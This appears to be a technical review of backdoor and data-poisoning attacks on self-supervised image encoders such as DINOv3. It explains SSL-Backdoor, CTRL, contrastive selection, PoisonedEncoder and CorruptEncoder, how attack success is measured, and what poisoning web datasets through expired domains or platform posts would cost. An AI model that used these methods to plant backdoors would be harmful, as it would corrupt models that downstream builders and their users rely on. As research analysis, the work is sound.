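# Threat models for backdoors in self-supervised learning: attacking the encoder alone or the downstream task as well

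## How self-supervised models are built, and where an attacker could reach them

Self-supervised learning trains a neural network on unlabelled data. The network learns by doing a task built from the data itself, such as recognising that two different crops come from the same photograph, so nobody has to label the pictures "stop sign" or "dog". This produces an encoder, a network that turns each input into a vector of numbers, called an embedding, so that similar inputs have embeddings that are close together. Other people then build models for particular jobs on top of the encoder, which takes far fewer labelled examples than training from scratch.

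A backdoor is a hidden rule that an attacker plants in such a model. The model behaves normally until a certain pattern, the trigger, appears in the input, and then it gives the answer the attacker chose. An attacker could plant the rule at several points in self-supervised learning, because strangers supply the data, one organisation trains the encoder and someone else builds the final model. Researchers disagree about which of these points a realistic attacker can reach, and how worrying the published attacks are depends heavily on the answer.

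### One encoder, from photographs to classifier

DINOv3, an image encoder from Meta, is a convenient example because *DINOv3* (Siméoni, Vo and colleagues, 2025) documents most of its history. Meta drew the training data from about 17 billion images in public Instagram posts. Whoever posted an image controlled what was in it. Instagram's moderation had already screened the posts for harmful content, but there is no obvious reason such a filter would block a dog photograph with a small coloured square in the corner.

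Meta's team then sorted the pool into clusters by the images' embeddings under an older encoder, DINOv2, and sampled evenly across the clusters to keep 1,689 million images, roughly one in ten. It also retrieved images that resembled those in chosen reference collections, and added some standard research datasets whole, including ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs whose labels this kind of training ignores. A stranger who posts images therefore can't know which of them will be kept, though sampling evenly across clusters keeps a larger share of the images in sparse clusters than in crowded ones.

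Meta controlled all of pre-training, including the architecture, the objective, and the further step of training smaller networks to imitate the largest one, which has 6.7 billion parameters. That control ended at release, because anyone can download an open encoder, change its weights (the numbers set by training) and upload the result. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) presents an attack designed for someone who does this, and for a provider who is dishonest from the start.

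The last stage is the downstream task, the specific job the encoder is used for. *RootQuantV2* (2026), for instance, uses DINOv3 to estimate the length and surface area of plant roots from underground photographs. The downstream builder picks the labelled data and runs the training, but doesn't control what happened to the encoder beforehand. The labelled data may also come from outside.

*Securing Self-supervised Data Curation for Foundation Models Robustness* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026) compares the pipelines behind DINOv2, LAION and DataComp and finds that all three draw on large volumes of unvetted external data. LAION and DataComp are huge public collections of web images with captions. The lack of vetting makes poisoning conceivable, but it doesn't show that an attacker could do it on purpose, which most of the attack literature assumes.

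In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) showed that an outsider could insert images into datasets published as lists of links. LAION, for example, publishes a list of web addresses and captions, and each user downloads the images afresh. Some of the listed domains have since expired, and anyone who buys one controls what later users download from it. Carlini and colleagues calculated that they could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 images, for $60. For $1,000, they could have controlled between 0.02% and 0.79% of each of the ten datasets they examined. They knew of no real attack on a web-scale dataset, and six of the ten have since adopted the integrity checks they recommended. Buying expired domains would not work against DINOv3, whose images came from posts on a platform. An attacker would have to post images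 there without knowing whether they would end up in the training data.

### What pre-training optimises

The best-known recipe is contrastive learning, and its standard example is SimCLR, which Chen, Kornblith and colleagues (2020), in *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations*, introduced. Take a batch of $N$ images. Make two altered copies, or views, of each by random cropping, colour distortion and blurring, which gives $2N$ views. The encoder $f$ turns each view into an embedding $h$, and a small extra network, the projection head $g$, turns $h$ into another vector $z$. For two views $i$ and $j$ of the same image, the loss is

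$$\ell_{i,j} = -\log \frac{\exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_j)/\tau)}{\sum_{k \neq i} \exp(\mathrm{sim}(z_i, z_k)/\tau)}$$

where $k$ runs over all the other views in the batch. Here $\mathrm{sim}$ is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, and $\tau$ is a constant, the temperature, that sets how sharply differences in similarity count. The fraction works like a probability: how confidently could one pick out view $i$'s true partner from everything else in the batch?

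For example, two images give four views, so view $i$ is compared with the other view of its own image and with two views of the other image. Suppose $\tau$ is 0.5 and view $i$ has similarities of 0.1 and 0 with the two views of the other image. If its similarity with the other view of its own image is 0.9, the fraction is about 0.73 and the loss about 0.31. If that similarity is only 0.1, the fraction drops to 0.35 and the loss rises to 1.04. Training adjusts the weights to lower this loss over all pairs, which makes the two views of an image more similar and views of different images less similar. After training, the developer discards the projection head and keeps the encoder.

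Any feature that both views share and other images lack can lower the loss, whether or not it belongs to an object. Chen and colleagues found that crops of one photograph tend to have similar colours, so a network can match them by colour histogram alone unless the colours are distorted during training. A pasted square that survives cropping and recolouring provides the same kind of shortcut, which attackers who can only supply images can exploit.

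The attack experiments use several methods related to SimCLR. MoCo v2 compares each view with a stored queue of earlier images instead of the rest of the batch. BYOL and SimSiam only pull matching views together, without comparing them with other images, and use other mechanisms to stop the encoder from giving every image the same embedding.

Masked image modelling instead trains an encoder by reconstructing hidden parts of an image. *Masked Autoencoders Are Scalable Vision Learners* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2021) divides each image into square patches, hides a random 75% of them and gives the encoder only the rest. A small decoder then predicts the missing pixels, and training minimises the mean squared error on the hidden patches. After training, the decoder is no longer needed, like SimCLR's projection head. Because this method never brings the embeddings of two views closer together,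 an argument about how a trigger survives contrastive learning may not hold for it. DINOv3 combines the two approaches, with one term in its objective for whole images and another for reconstructing the embeddings of hidden patches.

### Three ways to use an encoder

Suppose a firm wants to recognise traffic signs. The option that takes the least compute is a linear probe, in which the firm freezes the encoder, runs its labelled sign photographs through it and trains a linear classifier on the embeddings. In full fine-tuning, training also changes all the encoder's weights. The two methods can differ widely in accuracy. On ImageNet, He and colleagues' masked autoencoder reached 73.5% with a linear probe and 84.9% with full fine-tuning, while the same architecture trained from scratch on the labels reached 82.5%.

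Zero-shot use needs no labelled images, but it needs an encoder trained on images paired with text, such as OpenAI's CLIP. The firm building the classifier writes a sentence for each class, such as "A photo of a stop sign", and a companion text encoder embeds the sentences. A new image gets the class whose sentence embedding is most similar to the image's embedding.

How an encoder is used downstream affects what an attacker can do. A frozen encoder keeps any backdoor planted in it, whereas full fine-tuning rewrites the weights and might disturb the backdoor. Zero-shot use involves no downstream training for an attacker to tamper with. Practice varies. *RootQuantV2* keeps DINOv3 frozen and trains added layers, since unfreezing the top blocks brought no improvement. *DINOv3 Beats Specialized Detectors* (2026), which is about detecting doctored images, covers both full fine-tuning and low-rank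 adaptation, which trains small add-on matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged.

### Backdoors without labels

In the usual setting, the attacker picks a target class, which is the answer he wants the model to give, and a trigger, which may be a visible patch or a faint change spread over the whole image. *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain* (Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) defines the poisoning rate as $\rho = |I_p|/N$, the number of poisoned examples divided by the size of the training set. In *Backdoor Attacks on Self-Supervised Learning*, Saha, Tejankar and colleagues (2021) poisoned about 650 of some 130,000 images, a rate of 0.5%. The same rate on DINOv3's 1,689 million clustered images would mean more than eight million poisoned images. Saha and colleagues suggest that a few hundred might be enough even in a much larger dataset, which would make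 the rate the wrong measure, but they did not test this at that scale.

When training data has labels, the standard backdoor attack adds a trigger to images of many kinds and relabels them as the target class. The model learns to associate the trigger with that class because nothing else in those examples predicts the label. Labels have so much influence on what the model learns that an attacker may not need to alter the images. *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking* (2026) analyses FLIP, which plants a backdoor by changing only the labels.

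An attacker who poisons unlabelled data cannot choose its labels. Suppose the attacker pastes a square on a picture of a cat and wants the model to answer "dog". The contrastive loss only pulls two views of that picture together. The encoder may well learn to notice the square, but nothing ties the square to dogs. *An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* (2022) points out that this rules out most attacks from the supervised literature. The attacker has to build the association from the images alone, for instance by putting the trigger only on pictures that already show the target class. *Repurposing and Evaluating the (In)Feasibility of Dataset Poisoning enabled Watermarking* (Dai, Gao and colleagues, 2026) gives the loss of control over labels as the main reason poisoning is harder here than in supervised learning.

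In image-text training, a caption serves much the same purpose as a label, so Dai and colleagues exclude attacks that alter captions from their comparison as too close to relabelling. But someone who buys an expired domain controls only the images served from it, because the captions are stored in the published list. The buyer can choose a domain for the captions paired with its images, but can't change those captions.

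### Seven questions about access

Surveys often sort backdoors by the stage at which the attacker intervenes. Abbasi and colleagues separate poisoned data, altered weights and tampering when the model is used. This is too coarse for self-supervised learning, where "training data" may mean a billion unlabelled photographs or a few thousand labelled ones that belong to someone else. *Backdoor Attacks in the Supply Chain of Masked Image Modeling* (Shen, He and colleagues, 2022) divides attacks more usefully into pre-training, release and downstream phases. But two attackers at the same phase can differ in what they know, so anyone defining a usable threat model has to answer seven questions.

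1. Can the attacker add or alter pre-training data? Posting images that a scraper may collect is enough.
2. Can he control pre-training? This means choosing the objective or running the computation, which normally takes an insider or a dishonest provider.
3. Can he alter released weights? The provider can, and so can anyone who uploads a modified copy that users then trust.
4. Can he obtain images of the target class? A handful of reference images from the web is easy. Hundreds that must also end up in someone else's pre-training set are another matter.
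5. Can he foresee the downstream task? An attacker who wants "stop sign" must expect somebody to build a classifier that has such a class.
6. Can he add downstream data? For this he needs a route into one particular builder's labelled set.
7. Can he control downstream training? If he can, he can backdoor the finished classifier directly, and the encoder hardly matters.

An attacker who controls pre-training can also alter the encoder's weights, but someone who republishes another person's encoder may never have seen its training data and would then have to use shadow data, their own substitute dataset. Each additional capability makes the attack easier but leaves fewer people able to attempt it.

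In a data-only attack, the attacker can add or alter training examples but can't tamper with the training process or the weights. A release-stage attack alters an encoder's weights before users download it. Either is an upstream-only attack if downstream training stays clean. An end-to-end attack compromises both the encoder and the downstream training data. The term is unrelated to "end-to-end fine-tuning", which is another name for full fine-tuning.

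### Measuring success

Papers usually measure a backdoor by its attack success rate, the share of test images carrying the trigger that the model assigns to the target class. They differ over which images to include. Jia and colleagues add the trigger to the whole test set, so images that already belong to the target class count as successes when the model classifies them correctly. *Low-ASR Backdoors* (2026) calculates the rate using only images from other classes.

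An attack success rate measured on the whole test set needs to be compared with a baseline, the same rate measured on a model without a backdoor. On a balanced test set with ten classes, the baseline should be near 10%, and Dai and colleagues compare their results with that figure. It can be far higher on an unbalanced set. When Jia and colleagues tested on photographs of house numbers with "one" as the target, models without a backdoor scored 37.53% and 46.11%, because "one" is the most common digit in that set. Their attack scored far above this, so their conclusion stands, but the baseline could have accounted for much of a weaker attack's score.

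The flip rate goes more directly to what the trigger does. It is the share of non-target images whose prediction changes to the target class only when the trigger is present:

$$\text{flip rate} = \frac{|\{x \in D_{\text{nt}} : f(x) \neq t \text{ and } f(T(x)) = t\}|}{|D_{\text{nt}}|}$$

In this formula $f$ is the complete classifier, $D_{\text{nt}}$ the set of non-target images, $t$ the target class and $T(x)$ the image with the trigger added. *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models* (2020), a study of text models, uses a similar measure called the "Label Flip Rate", the share of non-target texts that a model assigns to the target class once they contain the trigger. The rate was 4.2% on a model with no backdoor. Any classifier wrongly assigns some inputs to the target class, and the comparison with the untouched input removes those mistakes.

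An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. A test set has 1,000 photographs of traffic signs, and 600 of them show "priority road" signs, the attacker's target class. The table shows how many images each model classifies as "priority road".

| True class | Images | Clean model, trigger on | Backdoored model, trigger off | Backdoored model, trigger on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority road | 600 | 580 | 580 | 590 |
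| Other signs | 400 | 20 | 20 | 60 |
| Total | 1,000 | 600 | 600 | 650 |

The attack success rate is 65% (650 out of 1,000), but the baseline is 60%. Of the 50 extra images, 10 really were priority-road signs, so the attacker gained nothing from them. If the 20 other signs that the backdoored model already misclassifies are still misclassified with the trigger on, the remaining 40 images give a flip rate of 40 out of 400, or 10%.

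Subtracting the baseline helps, but the remaining 5 points understate the attack, because 600 of the 1,000 images could never have flipped. The raw attack success rate also depends on the test set. On a balanced set of 100 priority-road signs and 900 others, the same model with the same error rates would have an attack success rate of about 23% instead of 65%.

A backdoored model's flip rate should be reported alongside a clean model's, since a patch can spoil a prediction just by covering part of the picture. When Saha and colleagues pasted their triggers on test images, the accuracy of clean BYOL models fell on average from 60.0% to 53.2%, but the number of images wrongly assigned to the target class also fell, from 19.2 to 15.4. Another trigger might increase that number even in a clean model if it happened to resemble the target class.

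## Poisoning unlabelled images of one chosen category

Saha and colleagues designed their attack, SSL-Backdoor, for the attacker with the least access, who can only put photographs on the web and hope that a scraper collects them. He has no influence on the training run and doesn't need to know the encoder's architecture or settings. He needs only pictures of one category, such as Rottweilers, and a small coloured square to paste on them.

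This attacker is a concern because he faces so few obstacles. Checking a billion photographs by hand would cost about as much as labelling them, and people use unlabelled data to avoid that cost. Several attackers could post images together. A single encoder can also be used in many classifiers whose builders never see the pre-training data, and keeping their own labelled images clean does nothing to stop the attack.

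### How a coloured square comes to mean "Rottweiler"

The attacker pastes the same square at a random place on each of his Rottweiler photographs and publishes them. Someone trains an encoder on a dataset that includes them. Someone else freezes this encoder and trains a linear probe on clean labelled images, with "Rottweiler" among the classes. The probe works normally on images without the square, but if the attacker pastes the square on a picture of a goose, for example, the probe classifies it as a Rottweiler.

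The association forms during pre-training. Two crops of a poisoned photograph might show the dog's head in one and its hind legs in the other, and training has to bring their embeddings together. The head and legs look different, but the square looks nearly the same in both crops, so detecting it is an easy way to lower the loss. Because the square appears only with Rottweilers, the encoder learns it as another feature of a Rottweiler. Saha and colleagues suggest that this feature is so easy to detect that it outweighs the rest of the picture, even in a photograph of a goose.

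They tested the attack on ImageNet-100, a random 100-category subset of ImageNet. They attacked ten categories in turn, each with its own trigger, and poisoned about 650 images each time, or half of the category. They then trained linear probes on 1% of the labels and counted false positives, meaning validation images from other categories that, with the trigger added, the probe assigned to the target category.

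These counts can be converted to rates by dividing them by the number of images that could become false positives. The validation set has 5,000 images, 50 from each category, so 4,950 are outside the target category. With BYOL as the training method and "Rottweiler" as the target, 966 of these (19.5%) became false positives, compared with 32 (0.6%) for a clean model. The table shows the averages over all ten target categories, converted in the same way.

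| Training method | Clean encoder, 1% of labels | Backdoored encoder, 1% of labels | Backdoored encoder, 10% of labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoCo v2 | 0.5% | 9.3% | 12.2% |
| BYOL | 0.3% | 29.1% | 37.8% |
| MSF | 0.3% | 16.8% | 30.1% |
| Jigsaw | 1.0% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| RotNet | 1.0% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

MSF works like BYOL but also pulls each image towards its nearest neighbours. Jigsaw and RotNet are older methods that never pull two views together: Jigsaw has the network put shuffled tiles back in order, and RotNet has it guess an image's rotation. The attack does almost nothing to either, as the explanation predicts. Their probes were right only about 20% of the time with 1% of the labels, so one might suspect that these encoders have too poor a notion of a Rottweiler for the trigger to attach to. But with 10% of the labels their accuracy rose to 36% and 40%, and the attack still failed. (It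 also had little effect on a masked autoencoder, though Saha and colleagues fine-tuned that whole model, which could be the reason.)

For the three methods that the attack works on, it worked better when there was more labelled data downstream. With more labels, the probe learns more precisely which region of the embedding space belongs to Rottweilers, and the images with the trigger are also in that region.

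The flip rates would be almost the same as these success rates. The average backdoored BYOL model produced 32.6 false positives without the trigger, so the trigger must have flipped at least 1,410 of the 1,442 images counted as successes. That puts the flip rate between 28.5% and 29.1%.

Success rates varied widely around these averages. With BYOL and 1% of the labels, they ranged from 5.8% for vacuum cleaners to 74.4% for gas masks. Each category had its own trigger, so the effect of the category can't be separated from that of the trigger. The attack on Rottweilers with MSF produced only 14 false positives, one fewer than the clean model. But accuracy on images with the trigger was 38.8%, against 53.9% for the clean model, so the trigger still caused errors, though it sent the images to classes the attacker hadn't chosen.

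### Why the square has to be in both views

In an earlier version of the paper, Saha and colleagues gave a different explanation of the attack, which is perhaps more natural but which their own later experiment counts against. Random cropping sometimes leaves the square in one view and cuts it out of the other, and they suggested that pulling the two views together ties the square directly to the dog.

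In that experiment, Saha and colleagues trained MoCo v2 so that the square could appear in only one of the two views of a poisoned photograph. They made the other view from the same photograph without the square. The average number of false positives fell from 461 to 52, compared with 23 for a clean model, whereas the attack should have worked very well if the earlier explanation were right. Pairs with the square in one view produced only about 7% of the attack's effect.

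The encoder may never have learned to detect the square under these conditions. To check, Saha and colleagues added photographs of random categories with the square in both views, which should have taught the encoder to detect it, and got 47 false positives. On its own, I would give this second result less weight than the first, because the extra photographs also taught the encoder to associate the square with every category.

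*An Embarrassingly Simple Backdoor Attack on Self-supervised Learning* supports the first result with a different experiment. It repeats SSL-Backdoor on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes, but always places the square in the lower right corner, where crops often remove it. The success rate fell from between 33% and 53%, depending on the training method, to about 11%, which is no better than chance.

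### A trigger that survives every crop

A small square is a poor trigger if it has to remain in both views. The same paper introduces the CTRL attack, whose trigger covers the whole picture. The attack separates an image's brightness from its colour, strengthens certain frequencies in the colour channels, and converts the result back into a picture. This adds a faint repeating pattern that appears in nearly any crop and is hard to see, because people are bad at noticing small changes in colour. As in SSL-Backdoor, the attacker adds the trigger only to images of the target category.

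The paper explains the attack with a simplified model. Let $x$ be a clean image of the target category, $r$ the trigger, and $x_*$ the image with the trigger added. Suppose the embedding of $x_*$ is a mixture of the other two embeddings:

$$f(x_*) = (1-\alpha) f(x) + \alpha f(r)$$

Here $\alpha$, between 0 and 1, is the trigger's weight in the mixture. Let $S(a, b)$ stand for the similarity between the embeddings of one view of $a$ and a second, separately altered view of $b$. For the poisoned image, the similarity that training tries to raise is then

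$$S(x_*, x_*) = (1-\alpha)^2 S(x, x) + \alpha^2 S(r, r) + \alpha(1-\alpha)\left[S(x, r) + S(r, x)\right]$$

The first term compares the clean image with itself, and the second compares the trigger with itself. The last term, the cross term, compares the image with the trigger. If $\alpha = 0.5$ and the embeddings have length 1, the first two terms can contribute at most 0.25 each, so the similarity can only be close to 1 if the cross term contributes about 0.5. This requires the embeddings of the trigger and the target category to point in nearly the same direction.

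Now add the trigger to an image $\tilde{x}$ of some other category. Without the trigger, its similarity to a target image would be about 0. If training has brought the similarity of matching views to at least $1-\epsilon$, the expected similarity with the trigger on is at least

$$\alpha - \frac{\epsilon}{2(1-\alpha)}$$

With $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\epsilon = 0.1$, this comes to 0.4. With $\alpha = 0.95$, it is slightly negative, so there is no guarantee. When the trigger dominates the embedding, it can make two views match without the target category.

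Much of this conclusion follows from the assumption about mixing, since a mixture of two vectors of length 1 can only have a length near 1 if the two almost coincide. A real encoder needn't mix embeddings so neatly, so the measurements are better evidence. For 1,000 images with the trigger, the experimenters found the 100 nearest clean images in the embedding space and counted how many belonged to the target category. As they made the trigger stronger, that share rose from 0 to 100% and then fell back to 0. The attack success rate also rose and fell, with a lag. In a supervised model it rose to about 100% and stayed there, which suggests that the two kinds of backdoor work differently.

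With 1% of the data poisoned, CTRL's success rate on CIFAR-10 was 85.3% with SimCLR, 61.9% with BYOL and 74.9% with SimSiam. On ImageNet-100 it was between 20.4% and 39.2%, against a baseline of about 1.5%, while SSL-Backdoor's was between 5.5% and 10.2%. (The paper's introduction gives SSL-Backdoor's rate on ImageNet-100 as 2% or less, which is inconsistent with the paper's own results.) The 99% in the abstract depends on using a much stronger trigger at test time than in the poisoned images. An attacker can do this because the trigger no longer has to go unnoticed in a training set, but it makes the trigger easier to see. CTRL is also less dependable than these results indicate, since both it and SSL-Backdoor almost completely failed on ImageNet-100 when Dai and colleagues later compared them in the same test.

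### Choosing a category without labels

Both attacks put the trigger on images of a single category, so the attacker has to find those images in data that has no labels. Someone who publishes his own photographs can do this easily, because he can recognise a Rottweiler. It is harder when the attacker can't interpret the dataset. *How to Craft Backdoors with Unlabeled Data Alone?* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of CEM500K, a collection of 500,000 electron microscope images. In the paper's threat model, the attacker tampers with some of the images in such a dataset and then offers unofficial copies for download. He has much more access than someone who only posts pictures, because he holds every image that the victim will train on.

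Wang and colleagues tried two ways to find images that probably belong to the same category. Both begin by running the dataset through an existing encoder. In the first, a standard clustering algorithm divides the embeddings into groups, and the attacker poisons images from the smallest group that is large enough. Most groups were fairly pure, but in some runs only about 20% of the selected images came from the same category. The method usually worked best with as many clusters as there were real categories, a number that an attacker who can't read the data may not know.

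The second method, contrastive selection, scores every image as the possible centre of a group. If the attacker wants to poison $M$ images, the score of image $x$ is

$$\ell(x) = \sum_{x^+ \in P_x} f(x)^\top f(x^+) - \sum_{x' \in N_x} f(x)^\top f(x')$$

where $P_x$ contains the $M$ images most similar to $x$ and $N_x$ the next $M$. The attacker poisons the group around the image with the highest score. Suppose $M$ is 3. An image whose nearest neighbours have similarities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.8, followed by 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, scores 1.9. Another has even closer neighbours, at 0.9, 0.9 and 0.9, but the next three are at 0.9, 0.8 and 0.8, so it scores only 0.2. It sits in the middle of a crowd, and a trigger on three of its neighbours would mark no natural group.

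Wang and colleagues derive the score from information theory. Adding a trigger to some images creates a new yes-or-no feature in the dataset, and they argue that an encoder will learn this feature most readily if it is as informative as possible about the rest of the image. Deriving the formula from this argument takes several approximations, so the experiments matter more. The table gives their results with SimCLR, where "purity" is the share of the selected images that belong to the most common category among them.

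| Selection method | CIFAR-10: purity | CIFAR-10: success rate | ImageNet-100: purity | ImageNet-100: success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 10.7% | 14.9% | 1.7% | 1.2% |
| Clustering | 86.9% | 98.8% | 94.3% | 40.3% |
| True labels, same category as clustering | 100% | 99.6% | 100% | 53.5% |
| Contrastive | 90.4% | 88.2% | 99.7% | 74.5% |
| True labels, same category as contrastive | 100% | 95.3% | 100% | 75.0% |

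Random selection fails, but on ImageNet-100 contrastive selection does almost as well as having the labels. Wang and colleagues describe the gap as less than 1%, which is true on that dataset, but on CIFAR-10 it is 7 points. Contrastive selection also beat clustering on ImageNet-100 with each of the other three training methods they tried. Both halves of the score were necessary on ImageNet-100, since using only one gave groups with a purity of about 40% and a success rate below 4%.

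The attacker doesn't choose the target class here. When measuring success, Wang and colleagues label as the target whichever class most of the images with the trigger end up in. Their method therefore finds some category that is easy to attack, which is enough for sabotage but of little use to an attacker who specifically wants images classified as "stop sign".

### Learning the target class after deployment

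An attacker who chooses which category to poison may still not know what the trigger will do, because the downstream task may have different classes. Yue, Lv and colleagues (2022) encountered this problem in *Invisible Backdoor Attacks Using Data Poisoning in the Frequency Domain*, where they added a frequency-based trigger to CIFAR-10 images of automobiles, trained encoders on the data with SimCLR and MoCo v2, and used the encoders for three downstream tasks.

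One task was STL-10, another set of everyday objects, which has a class for cars. The classifier labelled more than 99% of images with the trigger as "car", as the attacker intended. Another task was recognising German traffic signs, which has no car class. The classifier still put about 95% of images with the trigger in a single class, but this was the 30 speed limit with SimCLR and the 100 speed limit with MoCo v2. Yue and colleagues could only find out which class it would be by testing the trigger on the finished classifier, so they call the attack untargeted in this setting.

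CTRL behaved similarly when the target category was missing downstream. Images with a trigger meant for "truck" tended to be classified as buses, pickup trucks or trains. An attacker can therefore sometimes guess the outcome from what the categories have in common, though he couldn't predict a particular speed-limit class from the category "automobile". The uncertainty may not matter much if he can query the deployed classifier and will accept whatever class he gets, but if he needs a specific class, he has to poison a category that the downstream builder will also use.

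### Half a percent of the data, half of the category

SSL-Backdoor's main experiment poisons 650 images, which make up 0.5% of ImageNet-100 but 50% of the target category. For this same number of images, the earlier version of the paper gives an "injection rate" of 0.50, the share of the category, while the later version gives 0.5%, the share of the dataset. In the earlier version, Saha and colleagues start by poisoning the whole category, which they concede isn't feasible in practice.

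The category share is the number of poisoned images divided by the size of the target category, rather than the size of the whole dataset. In a balanced dataset with 100 categories, it is 100 times the poisoning rate. The table compares the main experiments on both measures.

| Experiment | Poisoned images | Poisoning rate | Category share | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSL-Backdoor, ImageNet-100, MoCo v2 | 650 | 0.5% | 50% | 9% |
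| SSL-Backdoor, full ImageNet, MoCo v2 | 1,300 | 0.1% | 100% | 2% |
| CTRL, CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 500 | 1% | 10% | 85% |
| CTRL, CIFAR-100, SimCLR | 500 | 1% | 100% | 69% |
| CTRL, ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 1,300 | 1% | 100% | 20% |
| Contrastive selection, CIFAR-10, SimCLR | 2,700 | 6% | about 55% | 88% |
| Contrastive selection, ImageNet-100, SimCLR | 700 | 0.6% | about 60% | 74% |

At a poisoning rate of 1% on CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, the attacker has put the trigger on every image of the target category. Only CTRL's result on CIFAR-10 comes from an attacker who poisoned a small share of the category, and the classifier there distinguishes just ten classes.

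Neither measure predicts success across experiments, because the triggers, image sizes and training methods differ too much. Within one set-up, success rose with the poisoning rate. When Saha and colleagues raised the rate on ImageNet-100 from 0.5% to 1%, which meant poisoning the whole category, the attack's success rate against MoCo v2 went from 9% to 34%. At 0.05%, or about 65 images, the attack had almost no effect. The attack also needed fewer images when they were all in one category. Poisoning 650 images in one category reduced accuracy on images with the trigger by about 5 points, roughly the same as poisoning 6,500 images spread over random categories.

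Saha and colleagues suggested that a few hundred poisoned images might be enough in a much larger dataset. Their experiment on the full ImageNet is the best available check on this, and the result isn't encouraging for the attacker. Poisoning all of the roughly 1,300 Rottweiler images produced only 1,013 false positives, about 2% of the validation images. This is partly because the full dataset contains many similar breeds, and four of the five classes that gained the most false positives were other dogs. In a second test, the researchers poisoned a tenth of the images in each of ten cat categories, again about 1,300 in total. "Egyptian cat" alone gained 1,538 false positives, more than "Rottweiler" had with its whole category poisoned. These are single runs, but they suggest that an attacker who only wants images classified as some kind of cat may not need to poison a large share of any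 one category.

### What half a category would cost on the web

Buying expired domains is the most promising way to get this much of a category into a real web-scale dataset. Carlini and colleagues found that $1,000 would buy control of at least 0.05% of LAION-400M, or about 200,000 images. The attacker would not have to wait for a dataset to age. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day of its release 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains available for $1,000 in total. Carlini and colleagues also bought some domains and logged the requests, and in six months they counted more than 800 dataset downloads that they could have poisoned.

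They then simulated an attack on an image-text model and needed only 1,000 poisoned images, or 0.00025% of LAION-400M, to get one chosen picture misclassified 60% of the time. This figure doesn't apply to SSL-Backdoor, because their attack targeted a particular picture instead of using a trigger that works on any picture. They also picked domains whose captions already named the class they wanted, and an encoder trained on images alone doesn't use captions.

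But the lack of captions also gives the attacker more freedom, because he can serve a Rottweiler with a square on it from every link he controls, whatever the caption was about. The links would otherwise be dead, so his images add to the real ones, and he has half of the category once he has added as many Rottweilers as there were before. The 200,000 images that $1,000 buys would be half of a category that had 200,000 real images, or one in every 2,000 in the dataset. If the category made up 1% of the dataset, as in ImageNet-100, he would need about 4 million images. Each image would have to be a different photograph, because near-copies are easy to filter out. He would also need victims who download the data after he takes over the domains and don't check it against the original.

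Attacking by posting images to a platform is harder. To fill half of a category that made up one in 2,000 of DINOv3's clustered images, an attacker would need more than 800,000 poisoned images to survive Meta's selection. Only about one image in ten survived, so the attacker would have to post roughly 8 million.

A sensible attacker would therefore pick something rare, such as the badge of a small company. If the dataset contains 500 pictures of it, one person could plausibly add another 500, and a curator who samples evenly across clusters might keep a larger share of them than of pictures of a common subject. But the poisoning rate would then be around one in a million, far below that of any published experiment with unlabelled images. The lowest rate at which SSL-Backdoor has had measured success is 0.1%, about a thousand times higher.

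## Composite images, learned triggers and a common test of six attacks

SSL-Backdoor and CTRL only add a trigger to images that already show the target class. The attacker needs hundreds of these images, and the attack depends on whether the encoder connects the trigger with whatever else is in them.

Later data-only attacks are meant to link the trigger to the target class more directly. PoisonedEncoder, CorruptEncoder and Noisy Alignment combine two different contents in one picture, so that random cropping will sometimes show the trigger in one view and the target class in the other. BLTO still puts the trigger on pictures of the target class, but uses a neural network to design the trigger.

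### Two contents in one picture

Liu, Jia and Gong (2022), in *PoisonedEncoder*, started with an attack that has no trigger. The attacker picks one particular photograph, say of a stop sign, and a class he wants it to get, say "speed limit". Ideally he would find the poisoned images $X_p$ that solve

$$\max_{X_p}\ \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{x_r \in R} \mathrm{sim}\big(f_{\theta^*}(x_t), f_{\theta^*}(x_r)\big) \quad \text{where} \quad \theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{CL}}(X_c \cup X_p;\theta)$$

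Here $x_t$ is the chosen photograph, $R$ is the attacker's set of reference images, $X_c$ is the clean pre-training data, and $\theta^*$ is the weights that contrastive training produces on the clean and poisoned images together. An encoder trained on the poisoned data should embed the stop sign close to speed-limit signs.

The attacker can't solve this problem because he knows neither the clean data nor the victim's loss. Instead, he pastes the stop sign and a speed-limit sign side by side in one image. Whenever one crop falls on the stop sign and the other on the speed-limit sign, the victim's training pulls the embeddings of the two crops together.

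With 50 reference images and 1% of CIFAR-10 poisoned, the attack succeeded in eight of ten trials when the downstream task was STL-10. The average similarity in the formula rose from 0.18 to 0.69. But with "dog" as the target class, the attack succeeded in only 11% of trials. The downstream classifier recognised about half of real dogs, and an embedding close to that of a misclassified dog does not help the attacker.

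To turn this into a backdoor, Liu and colleagues replaced the single photograph with 500 pictures from other classes, all carrying the same trigger. They again pre-trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on STL-10. With "airplane" as the target class, the classifier classified 96.54% of the images with the trigger as airplanes.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Data Poisoning based Backdoor Attacks to Contrastive Learning*, refined the idea into CorruptEncoder. The attacker cuts the object out of its reference image and pastes it onto an unrelated background together with the trigger. This keeps the encoder from associating the trigger with the reference image's original background, and it lets the attacker choose the layout. For square crops with side $s$, let $p_1(s)$ be the probability that the first crop lies inside the object, and $p_2(s)$ the probability that the second contains the whole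 trigger and no part of the object. The attacker wants to maximise the average over crop sizes up to the largest possible size $S$:

$$p = \frac{1}{S}\int_0^S p_1(s)\,p_2(s)\,ds$$

Zhang and colleagues proved that the object should sit at the edge of the picture with the trigger in the middle of the remaining space. They found numerically that the picture should be about twice as wide as the object, or twice as tall.

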